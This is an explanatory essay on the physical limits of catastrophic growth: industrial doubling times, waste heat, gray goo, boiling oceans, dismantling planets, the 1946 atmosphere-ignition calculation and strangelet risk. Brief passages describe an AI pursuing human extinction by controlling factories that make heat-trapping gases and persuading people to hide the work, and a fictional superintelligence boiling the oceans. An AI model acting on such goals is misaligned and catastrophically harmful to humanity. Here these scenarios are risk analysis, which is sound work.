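In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast industry as a whole could grow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the cognitive work people do. He assumes that robots and computers replace all workers, that production methods stay as they were in 2017, and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. Under these assumptions, output doubles roughly every year.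 Doubling would take closer to two years if the economy gave up fossil fuels, and 20 months if it kept them but reinvested only half of its output.

The present economy could not start growing at that rate because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery and metal, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*. Binder therefore expects the first doubling to take several years. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates that cheaper, shorter-lived equipment would reduce the later doubling time to between four and eight months.

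Davidson and Hadshar reach a similar figure with two cruder estimates. The first is based on American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to about half of its physical capital. This suggests a doubling time of two years, and they think AI management could shorten it by a factor of two to four. The second is based on a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Including the cost of new factories raises this to a year or two, and cheap AI labour may bring it down again. They settle on about a year, although they write "a few years" in one appendix.

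*The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that growth will accelerate, because manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so the paper suggests that the shortest possible doubling time for machines is days or weeks. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible design. If it hasn't, machines might double faster than animals. Learning curves are too uncertain to show how much faster. Extended over a billionfold increase in robots, they give doubling times from a few days to less than a second, and the shortest of these are impossible because no factory could build its own replacement that quickly.

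Other critics doubt that growth could get so far. In the discussion below *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader thought advanced computer chips could limit growth, perhaps only after the fourth doubling, because chip production is complex and slow to expand. Binder, who had not studied chip production in detail, replied that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that planners can make up for long delays by building more capacity.

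*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) examines the current capacity of robot makers. The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If demand surged, the supply of precision gears would limit production to about 500,000 a year until gear makers expanded. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Across the main types of robot, output has been doubling about every three years on average. The study assumes human managers and workers and leaves out robots that build robots, so it describes the start of an expansion better than its later stages.

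| Estimate | Doubling time | Time for 12 to 13 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, electrified industry | nearly 2 years | about 25 years |
| Binder, production methods of 2017 | about 1 year | about 13 years |
| Davidson and Hadshar, at first | about 1 year | about 13 years |
| *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* | 4 to 8 months | 4 to 8 years |
| Binder, energy supply alone | 10 days to a month | 4 months to a year |

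The yearly figure has the firmest basis because it comes from existing factories, but it assumes that machines can do every job in the supply chain. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. That is only a little over four doublings, so further growth would depend on automating the remaining tasks.

### The heat limit

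Nearly all the energy that people or machines use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The radiated power rises as the fourth power of the temperature, measured from absolute zero. Temperature therefore rises as the fourth root of the power that the planet has to get rid of. In the model of Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*,

new temperature = old temperature × (1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4).

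The Earth's mean surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 degrees Celsius. The table applies the formula to energy from sources that add new heat, such as fossil fuels, fission and fusion.

| Energy use | Doublings from today | Mean surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0 | 15 °C |
| 100 times today's | 6.6 | 16 °C |
| 1,000 times | 10 | 26 °C |
| 6,300 times (equal to absorbed sunlight) | 12.6 | 69 °C |
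| 10,000 times | 13.3 | 92 °C |
| 1 million times | 20 | 750 °C |

Today's waste heat is 0.04 watts per square metre and warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. But Balbi and Lingam find that if energy use grows at 1 per cent a year, an Earth-like planet becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. If energy use doubled every year, the same growth would take about 14 years. Improving efficiency enough to cut waste heat tenfold would then add only a little over three years.

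A solar panel adds heat to the planet when it absorbs light that the ground would have reflected back into space. Dark surfaces such as the sea reflect little light, so panels there add almost no heat. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar power thermodynamically safe for computing because sunlight that reaches the ground becomes heat whether or not a panel uses it first, but this is nearly true only on dark surfaces. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels on ground that reflects 30 per cent of the light would add 0.3 joules of heat per joule of useful energy. A panel that turns only a quarter of the light into electricity absorbs just as much but delivers a quarter of the energy, so it adds about 1.2 joules of heat per joule.

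The warming that solar power on Earth can cause is nevertheless limited, unlike the warming from nuclear power. The formula gives a maximum of about 27 degrees, which would require the planet to reflect no light at all. Sunlight beamed down from collectors in space is not subject to this limit, because it counts as new heat. For people, the more immediate danger from a solar-powered machine economy would be the loss of land, because crops cannot grow under panels.

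### Replicators that eat the biosphere

The fastest replicators analysed in detail so far are microscopic. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" might spread on the wind and reduce all life to dust within days, an idea that became known as "gray goo". The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas first analysed this idea quantitatively in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), where he calls the process "ecophagy", the eating of an ecosystem.

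Such machines would attack living things because they contain both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock has little of either. The natural radioactivity in a cubic metre of rock produces less than a millionth of a watt, and the designs he considered need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre of machinery.

Freitas estimates that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. If copying speed were the only limit, the descendants of one such machine could convert the whole biosphere in just over two hours. A shortage of sulphur might make this take up to 41 times as long. Replicators released in one place and carried by the wind would also need about a month to reach the other side of the Earth, but releasing them in many places would avoid that delay.

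Heat imposes a tighter limit. Turning living matter into diamond-like machinery would use about 100 megajoules per kilogram, and the biosphere has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. Converting all of it would release about 5 × 10²³ joules, slightly more energy than the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs released. To warm the Earth by no more than 4 degrees, the replicators would have to take at least about 20 months over the final round of copying. If they took 12 days, the mean temperature would reach the boiling point of water and the living matter they feed on would start to cook.

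Fast replicators would reach this limit early. If the maximum temperature were 300 kelvin (27 degrees Celsius), they would have to slow down once they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001 per cent of the biosphere. Each doubling after that would take twice as long as the one before, and the last 17 doublings would together take about seven months.

Freitas concludes that replicators could not both spread quickly and stay hidden, and that people monitoring for them would have time to respond. He treats 4 degrees of warming as close to the threshold for immediate detection. That is cautious, because the extra heat would be about 20 watts per square metre, and satellites already track changes of around one watt per square metre in the Earth's heat balance. But detection only helps if somebody can stop the machines, and for that he relies on similarly sophisticated defensive nanotechnology,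 which, like the replicators, does not exist.

Freitas's times could also be too long. He assumes that the whole mass of the biosphere becomes replicators, but elsewhere he estimates that only the carbon, about 23 per cent of it, could. Counting only the carbon would cut his 20-month estimate to about five months. Processes that wasted almost no energy could in theory finish within an hour, although nobody has designed one. On the other hand, burning the entire biosphere would yield only about 10²³ joules, and Freitas accepts that chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all of it.

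### Oceans as coolant

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its story, a superintelligence boils the oceans by using them as coolant. A page on the book's website, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, describes the ending as their best guess at what is physically possible. It cites Freitas for the boiling oceans and gives no calculation.

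Freitas's replicators could not boil the oceans. The oceans have a mass of 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms and a mean temperature of about 4 degrees Celsius. Heating a kilogram of water from there to 100 degrees takes 0.4 megajoules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.3. The total is

1.36 × 10²¹ kg × 2.7 × 10⁶ J/kg = 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules,

about 7,000 times the heat from converting the entire biosphere. (The steam would raise the air pressure to more than 200 times its present value, so the water would boil at a much higher temperature, but this changes the total only slightly.) It is six million years of the world's present energy supply, or about ten seconds of the Sun's output.

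Power matters as much as total energy, because a hot planet loses heat quickly. By the fourth-root formula, bringing the surface to 100°C takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of new heat, nearly twice the sunlight the Earth absorbs. At that level the planet radiates all the extra heat, leaving none to make steam. With 10¹⁸ watts, about 50,000 times today's energy use, boiling the oceans away would take about 150 years. Doing it in one year would take about 10²⁰ watts, between 22 and 23 doublings of today's energy use.

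The formula leaves out water vapour, which traps heat, so the real threshold is lower. A planet with oceans and a very moist atmosphere can radiate only about 300 watts per square metre, and the Earth already absorbs about 235. Above the 300-watt limit, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated, a process called a runaway greenhouse effect. About 3 × 10¹⁶ watts of new heat might be enough to start it, which is some 1,600 times today's energy use, or fewer than 11 doublings. The oceans would then take thousands of years or more to evaporate.

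Ordinary solar power on the ground could not supply 10¹⁸ watts of new heat, but fusion could if people learned to run it on that scale. The oceans contain enough deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, to release about 10³¹ joules, thousands of times the energy needed to boil them.

The oceans could serve as a coolant only once. They would absorb 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules as they boiled away, but the steam would stay on the planet and eventually have to radiate that heat into space. Ejecting the steam from Earth would take 63 megajoules per kilogram, over twenty times the heat it had absorbed. If the machines still produced 10²⁰ watts of heat after the oceans had boiled, the surface would reach at least 1,300 degrees.

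The scenario breaks no law of physics, but it would happen only at a late stage of growth. Ten doublings from today, the mean temperature would be 11 degrees higher, and heat would already make large parts of the Earth deadly to people. A system that had grown that much could also avoid the heat by putting its machines in space.

### Trapping sunlight instead of making heat

Warming a planet takes far less energy if the Sun provides the heat. According to the figures in Balbi and Lingam, the greenhouse gases people have added to the air trap about 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times the heat that all human energy use gives off. The gases keep trapping heat for as long as they remain in the air, and nobody has to supply more energy.

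*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) tests the hypothesis that no scenario exists in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and considers nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that nuclear weapons and ordinary climate change would probably leave survivors. But industry could make much more powerful heat-trapping gases, and a smaller mass of them than the plastic people produce each year could leave no habitable place on Earth.

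Warming the Earth by 11 degrees through direct heating would take a thousand times today's energy supply, running continuously. The present economy can already support production on the scale of the plastics industry, so energy requirements offer little protection against a catastrophe caused by that kind of production. The main obstacles to it are control and secrecy.

An AI system would need to have human extinction as a goal, control the necessary factories, persuade people to help and to hide the work, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks all of this would be immensely hard, though not impossible. The RAND report, as quoted by the technology news site The Sociable, calls heating by such gases a true extinction threat even without AI, but says AI's part in it is unclear.

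### Pulling planets apart

The most energy that anyone could need to destroy a planet is the amount that would separate all its pieces against their own gravity. Lifting one kilogram from the Earth's surface to a great distance takes 63 megajoules. As the planet shrinks, its gravity weakens and each further kilogram takes less. For a sphere of uniform density the average is three-fifths of the first value, so the total is

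(3/5) × G × M² ÷ R = 2.2 × 10³² joules,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Earth's mass and R its radius. The real figure is about a tenth higher, because the Earth's core is denser than its outer layers. Per kilogram this is a little less than the energy in a kilogram of petrol, but the Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms.

The Sun takes about a week to emit the energy needed to pull the Earth apart. The Earth would take some 60 million years to absorb that much sunlight, and fusing all the deuterium in the oceans would release less than a tenth of it. Pulling the Earth apart would therefore require collecting energy in space on an enormous scale.

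An industry on the Earth's surface could not use the Sun's full output either. According to the blog Do the Math, the Earth is smaller than the Sun, so it would have to be hotter than the Sun's surface to radiate the same power, at about 60,000 degrees. Energy use that grew by 2.3 per cent a year would reach the Sun's full output within 1,400 years.

In *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, propose that a civilisation might instead collect the Sun's output by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Mercury is close to the Sun and has weak gravity. Separating all of its material would take about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, less than a hundredth of the figure for the Earth.

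The sunlight falling on Mercury would take over 300,000 years to provide the energy needed to dismantle it. The scheme is faster because it uses power from solar collectors in orbit to build more collectors. It starts with one square kilometre of collectors, which turn a third of the sunlight they receive into useful power. A tenth of this power lifts material off the planet, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram, and the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the material is suitable for new collectors, which take five years to make and put into orbit. On these assumptions, Mercury is completely dismantled in 31 years, and most of its mass is removed in the last four.

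Half of Mercury would provide enough material. Spread over a sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance, it would weigh about four kilograms per square metre, about forty times as much as Binder's plastic film. An accelerator larger than a planet would also need material and power on this scale.

The timetable looks optimistic because of the heat the work would produce. If 1 per cent of the lifting energy heated the ground during the last four years, Mercury's surface would have to reach about 2,100 degrees to radiate it, which is hot enough to melt rock and iron. The departing material could carry that heat away, but not the heat from refining, which might use several times as much energy as lifting, so most of the refining would have to happen in orbit. The scheme also assumes fully automatic mines and factories that work reliably from the start.

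A swarm like this would endanger the Earth by blocking sunlight, even if it sent no energy to the planet. The fourth-root law also applies to cooling. If the collectors blocked a tenth of the Sun's light evenly in all directions, the Earth's mean temperature would fall by about 7 degrees, and spreading ice would then cool the planet further by reflecting more light. If they blocked all of it, the oceans would freeze over.

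## Igniting the atmosphere: the calculation of 1942 to 1946

Dismantling a planet would take an industry in space, partly because few stores of energy on the Earth are large enough. The nitrogen in the air is one of those few. When two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can rearrange into magnesium and helium and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). At that rate, the nitrogen in one cubic metre of air could release as much energy as 13 kilotonnes of TNT, and all the nitrogen in the atmosphere could release 2.4 × 10³² joules, about as much as it would take to pull the Earth apart.

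Nobody would have to gather the fuel, because it is the air itself. If a burning patch of air could ignite the air around it, one large enough spark would ignite the whole atmosphere.

### The question raised at Berkeley

In the summer of 1942, physicists met at the University of California, Berkeley, to discuss how an atomic bomb might work. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough for its nitrogen to fuse. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb, thought it very unlikely that this fusion would become a chain reaction.

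J. Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, took the idea seriously enough to travel to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how electrons scatter light. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided they needed more experiments because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Accounts differ on how worried the physicists were. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would let the project continue only if the calculated chance of disaster was below three in a million. Some later writers treated this threshold as the calculated risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* recounts that Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" because he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's work.

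The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945 and released about as much energy as 20 kilotonnes of TNT. A year later, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, which physicists usually call LA-602. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier report in 1943, but the version now public dates from after the test. LA-602 compares the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and gives no probability of disaster.

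### Gains against losses

A burning region can spread only if fusion heats each new layer of air faster than the layer loses heat. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore calculated both rates for air at a given temperature.

Two nitrogen nuclei repel each other strongly because each has seven positive charges. They need about 8.5 MeV of collision energy to touch. With less, they can react only by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle occasionally passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb over. The chance of tunnelling falls exponentially as the energy decreases.

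Nobody knew the true cross section, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous value they thought possible wherever they were unsure. They supposed that nuclei with enough energy to touch would always fuse, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns. They also supposed that every fusion would release the full 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy would stay in the burning air. The gain is then

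energy gain per nucleus = ½ × N × σ × v × 17.7 MeV,

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei per cubic metre (4 × 10²⁵), σ the cross section and v the average speed at which nuclei approach each other. The factor of a half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

Physicists often express very high temperatures as energies, and 10 MeV corresponds to 116 billion degrees. At that temperature v is about 19,000 kilometres per second. Each nucleus would fuse after about seven microseconds on average, and the gain would be 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

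The hot region loses energy through its electrons. Fast nuclei pass some of their energy to the electrons around them, and when an electron swerves past a nucleus, it emits X-rays called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to these X-rays that they escape the hot region.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller defined the safety factor as the loss divided by the gain. A fire could spread only if this factor fell below 1. Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* gives their lowest value as about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV. The other safety factors in this table are rough estimates from the same assumptions, with tunnelling included.

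| Temperature | In degrees | Collisions with enough energy to touch | Safety factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 MeV | 12 million | practically none | astronomically large |
| 1 MeV | 12 billion | 0.2 per cent | several hundred |
| 3 MeV | 35 billion | 23 per cent | about 6 |
| just above 10 MeV | over 116 billion | about 80 per cent | 1.6 |

A bomb heats the surrounding air to a few million degrees, close to the temperature in the table's first row. The three physicists called the fall in the safety factor at higher temperatures "disquieting", and a factor of 1.6 is small for a calculation with so many unknowns. But it would be very hard to reach the temperature at which the factor falls that low.

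### Why a bigger trigger does not help

Fusion would stop in a small pocket of very hot air, because the fast helium nuclei it produces would escape before giving up their energy. LA-602 gives the distance they travel as 57 metres, so the trigger would have to heat a sphere of at least that radius.

Heating that much air to 10 MeV takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ joules, roughly fifteen times the energy of all the nuclear warheads available for use today and more than a million times that of the Trinity bomb. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would heat the air, so a bomb would have to release at least a hundred times the energy needed for the heating. The sphere would also expand by its own radius in about four microseconds, before most of its nuclei had fused.

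Even if somebody found the energy, a larger fireball would lose heat in another way. Its X-rays escape less easily because they hit electrons on the way out, and the hot electrons give up energy to them. Trapped radiation keeps a star hot, but in air this scattering at first cools the fire. The extra loss, named after Compton, becomes important once the fire is some tens of metres across. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's abstract, which relies on this effect to rule out a chain reaction even with bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres.

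A fireball large enough to trap all of its radiation would need far more fuel than air contains to stay hot enough for nitrogen to fuse. The energy density of radiation rises as the fourth power of the temperature. Burning every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic metre of air releases 5.5 × 10¹³ joules, enough to fill that cubic metre with radiation at only 16 million degrees, about the temperature at the centre of the Sun. At that temperature, nitrogen nuclei would have to tunnel through their electrical repulsion to fuse, which reduces the fusion rate by a factor of about e³⁷⁰, so in practice they do not fuse.

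The atmosphere therefore cannot sustain fusion, whether or not its radiation escapes. If the radiation escapes, the air loses heat faster than fusion can supply it. If the radiation stays, it absorbs all the energy the fuel can supply, and the temperature remains much too low for fusion to sustain itself. A larger or better-designed trigger, even one designed by an AI system that knew everything about bombs, would burn more nitrogen near the explosion, but the burning would not spread.

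Denser air would not change this much. Michael Wiescher, a nuclear astrophysicist at the University of Notre Dame, told Advanced Science News in *Could a nuclear explosion set Earth's atmosphere on fire?* (2024) that the atmosphere is not dense enough to burn, and that even air as dense as Venus's, about a hundred times denser, would be less dense than water. If the air is transparent to radiation, density hardly affects the safety factor, because fusion and bremsstrahlung both increase with the square of density. Density matters more if the air traps the radiation, because denser air has more fuel in each cubic metre. But a hundredfold increase in density would raise the final temperature only about threefold, to about 50 million degrees, which is still far too cool for nitrogen to fuse.

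### The oceans

Water is about 800 times denser than air and contains hydrogen, which fuses more easily than nitrogen. Before the American underwater test of 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman worried that a bomb might set off fusion in the sea. Similar rumours were so common that the admiral in charge of the tests assured the public that the bomb would not turn the oceans into gas.

Bethe answered the question by comparing the bomb with stars in a 1946 essay, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists republished in 2020. He pointed out that the material around a bomb stays well below the 20 million degrees then thought typical of a star's centre. Nuclear reactions there must therefore be rarer than in stars, which take billions of years to use up their fuel. At stellar temperatures, hydrogen is about 10,000 times less likely to react with oxygen than with carbon or nitrogen, and Wiescher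 notes that the oxygen reaction also releases very little energy. Two ordinary hydrogen nuclei are even less likely to fuse, and an average hydrogen nucleus at the centre of the Sun takes billions of years to do so.

Deuterium is different, because its nuclei fuse readily at around 100 million degrees. But only about one in 6,000 of the hydrogen atoms in the oceans is deuterium. If all the deuterium in a bucket of seawater fused, the energy would also have to heat all the other atoms, so the water would reach at most about a million degrees, roughly a hundredth of the temperature needed to ignite the next bucket.

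In 1975 the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley revived the fear in the Bulletin and called for a new computer calculation. Weaver and Wood (1979), two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published a more general analysis in *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They considered both gas hotter than the radiation within it and gas at about the same temperature as that radiation. They also included chain reactions in which the products of one fusion cause others, and concluded that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

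Weaver and Wood also calculated that an ocean with twenty times as much deuterium could burn, but only after an explosion of 20 million megatonnes, about 400,000 times the largest bomb ever tested. The asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs released five or six times that much energy, but spread it through some two trillion tonnes of rock, so nothing came close to fusion temperatures.

### What later measurements found

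LA-602 had assumed a cross section that nobody had measured. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator partly to measure it. Alexander Zucker, the young physicist who made the measurements, was not told directly why anyone wanted them.

Wiescher writes in one account that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate, but in another, written with Langanke, that fusion proved less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. Both can be true if Teller's figure was an upper limit, as Wiescher also suggests. Measurements published in 1976 indicate that the cross section probably never exceeds 1 barn, half the assumed value. Halving the cross section halves the energy gain, so the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 3.

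Wiescher and Langanke also identify a lasting worldwide effect of nuclear explosions that three very capable physicists overlooked in the 1946 analysis. Neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen in the air into carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and by the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. This reaction could not have spread a fire, because it releases only about 0.6 MeV and uses up a neutron without producing another.

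### Castle Bravo

A worse oversight came to light on 1 March 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatonnes, but it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

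The designers of Castle Bravo were experts in the same kind of physics as Konopinski, Marvin and Teller, and they were wrong by a factor of 2.5. An error of that size in the dangerous direction would more than cancel a safety factor of 1.6, so it matters whether the calculation for the atmosphere could have a similar error.

The two calculations had different aims. The Bravo team wanted the most likely yield of a device that they had designed to burn, so a reaction they left out could easily make the true yield higher. LA-602 looked for an upper limit, and its assumptions leave little room for a missing reaction to exceed it. Two fast nitrogen nuclei have to touch before they can react, so their cross section cannot be much larger than their size. (Slow neutrons can have cross sections far larger than a nucleus, but they feel no electrical repulsion.)

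The masses of the nuclei also limit the energy a reaction can release. Two nitrogen nuclei merging completely into silicon would release 27 MeV, about one and a half times the assumed amount. If every collision released that much, the energy losses would still slightly exceed the gains at the worst temperature, even with the 2-barn cross section.

Part of the case for safety does not depend on cross sections. At one billion degrees, nitrogen in air would still fuse far too slowly for the reaction to spread, yet filling a cubic metre with radiation at that temperature takes about 14 million times as much energy as the nitrogen in it could release. This ratio depends only on nuclear masses and the law of thermal radiation, which physicists have measured very precisely, so an error as large as Bravo's would not change it.

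The tests are weaker evidence. The largest, a Soviet bomb of about 50 megatonnes in 1961, did not ignite the air, but this shows only that a bomb of that size cannot do it. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended LA-602 by allowing for a remote possibility that the air might burn in some more complicated way. They called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. The measurements at Oak Ridge and the analysis by Weaver and Wood later supplied much of that work.

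## Strange matter and the argument from cosmic rays

The nitrogen in the air is a poor nuclear fuel, and no known nuclear reaction can release energy from iron. But if one hypothesis about quarks is right, all the matter on Earth, including nitrogen and iron, contains energy that a small trigger might release.

Protons and neutrons each consist of three quarks of the two lightest kinds, up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier, and particles that contain it usually decay within about a nanosecond. Arnold Bodmer in 1971 and Edward Witten in 1984 proposed that matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might nevertheless be more stable than any ordinary nucleus. Physicists call this strange matter, and a lump of it about the size of a nucleus is a strangelet.

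The idea depends on the exclusion principle, the quantum rule that prevents two identical quarks from occupying the same state. In a dense lump, the low-energy states fill up, and further quarks must occupy higher-energy ones. Strange quarks have their own low-energy states, so turning some up and down quarks into strange ones can lower the total energy. Strange matter is the more stable form if this reduction is larger than the energy added by the strange quarks' extra mass. Iron, the usual standard for a stable nucleus, has about 930 MeV per three quarks, and *Deformed Compact Objects in General Relativity and Modified Gravity* (2026) gives about 829 MeV as a typical model estimate for strange matter.

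Even if strange matter had only 10 MeV less energy per nucleon than ordinary matter, converting the whole Earth would release about 6 × 10³⁹ joules, some 25 million times the energy needed to pull the planet apart. The strangelet that triggered the conversion could be very small. One as heavy as 200 protons has a rest energy of 3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, about 1/200 of the energy of one gold collision at RHIC.

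Ordinary nuclei would survive even if the hypothesis were true. To become a strangelet, an iron nucleus would have to turn dozens of its quarks into strange quarks almost simultaneously. Changing only one or a few raises its energy, so there is a very high energy barrier to conversion. Guerrini, Pagliara and colleagues (2026), in *Coexistence of strange quark stars and neutron stars*, describe ordinary matter as metastable in this case, with a lifetime far longer than the age of the universe.

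### What a dangerous strangelet would need

In their 1999 safety study for RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues set out four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter must be stable in bulk without outside pressure. A strangelet small enough for a collision to produce must last long enough to come to rest in matter, which takes about a ten-millionth of a second. The strangelet must also be negatively charged, and the collision must be able to produce it.

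Small strangelets are less stable because forming a surface takes energy, and small lumps have a lot of surface for their volume. CERN's later study, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), cites an estimate that this adds 50 MeV for every three quarks in a strangelet as heavy as 20 protons, and 85 MeV in one as heavy as 10. That could easily cancel the energy saved by the strange quarks. *Strangelet Searches from Neutron Stars, Binary Mergers, and Gamma-Ray Bursts* (Das, 2025) puts the smallest stable strangelet at 50 to 200 proton masses, depending on the model.

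The lump's charge depends on its mix of quarks. An up quark has a charge of +2/3, and down and strange quarks have −1/3 each, so equal numbers of all three cancel out. Strange quarks are heavier and should be slightly less common, which leaves a positive charge. Stronger forces between the quarks could make strange quarks common enough to turn the charge negative, but the same forces would tend to make the lump unstable. Most physicists therefore expect a positive charge, although Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved it.

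A positively charged strangelet attracts electrons and becomes the nucleus of an unusually heavy atom. One with a charge of 7 would behave chemically like nitrogen. It repels other nuclei, just as nitrogen nuclei in the air repel each other, and at room temperature it has practically no chance of tunnelling through that repulsion. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that a strangelet with a charge of 6, containing all the matter of two gold nuclei, would fuse with hydrogen at a rate of about 10⁻²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ per second.

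A negative strangelet would attract nuclei. After absorbing one, it would release energy and become positive, so it could not absorb more. But if its most stable state was negative, it would capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. A larger strangelet would capture electrons faster, so it would grow exponentially. The growth might end if the strangelet reached a stable positive form, if no slightly larger size was stable, or if the heat broke it up. Jaffe and colleagues could neither confirm nor exclude any of these possibilities, and they knew of no absolute barrier to rapid growth.

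### Ice cubes in a furnace

A collision between heavy nuclei supplies plenty of quarks and energy, but it is far too hot for a strangelet to form. A few MeV per proton or neutron is enough to break up a nucleus, and probably a strangelet too. That corresponds to a temperature of tens of billions of degrees, while the matter in these collisions exceeds a trillion degrees.

The comparison needs some care, because small nuclei do form in this heat. In *Strange quark matter as dark matter* (2024), Di Clemente, Casolino and colleagues call this result from the LHC rather surprising and suggest that a similar process might have made strangelets in the early universe. But the safety argument depends on how often larger lumps form, and each added proton or neutron makes a lump much rarer. Ellis and colleagues use the approximate formula

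reduction for each added particle = e^(−(m − μ)/T),

where m is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, T is the temperature expressed as an energy and μ measures how many more protons and neutrons there are than their antiparticles. At the LHC μ is small and T is about 165 MeV, so each particle reduces the number of lumps by a factor of nearly 300. For an ordinary nucleus with ten particles, the total reduction is about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. The chance of making even one such nucleus in this way during the LHC's whole planned programme was about 10⁻¹³, and a strangelet of the same size would be rarer still.

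For RHIC, Jaffe and colleagues estimated the chance of making a negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons. From measurements at lower energies they took a factor of 0.02 for each added proton or neutron, and they assumed a factor of 0.2 for each strange quark. Starting from a pair of particles, which almost every collision produces, the strangelet needs 18 more particles and 22 strange quarks:

0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶ per collision.

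The chance over RHIC's planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions was therefore about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. This estimate is too high because it assumes that the assembled particles would always merge into strange matter. The data also suggested that the factor for each strange quark might be as small as 0.03, which would reduce the chance much further.

Strangelets are harder to form at higher collision energies. The debris is at least as hot, and the protons and neutrons are spread more thinly. RHIC was therefore less likely to produce strangelets than earlier accelerators, and the LHC is less likely to than RHIC.

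### Theory and searches up to 2026

Nobody can calculate from first principles whether strange matter is stable, because the equations of quark theory, though well established, can't be solved for cold matter this dense. Physicists therefore rely on simplified models, which give different results. Di Clemente and colleagues report that evidence, especially from heavy-ion collisions, has ruled out most of the parameter values that made strange matter stable in the models of 1984. However, quarks might form pairs, as electrons do in a superconductor, and this could lower the energy enough to make strange matter stable. *Nonstrange and strange quark matter at finite temperature within modified NJL model* (2025) describes a model in which either strange matter or quark matter without strange quarks can be the most stable form.

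Neutron stars are the most likely places to find strange matter, because the pressure inside them might be high enough to make it. If the hypothesis is right, every neutron star could in principle turn into a strange star. A small droplet of strange matter would have to form first, and it would shrink away unless it was larger than a critical size. Guerrini and colleagues calculate that a newborn star converts once the energy barrier to forming such a droplet falls to about 167 times the thermal energy. In some versions of their model, a typical neutron star never reaches that point, so neutron stars and strange stars could both exist.

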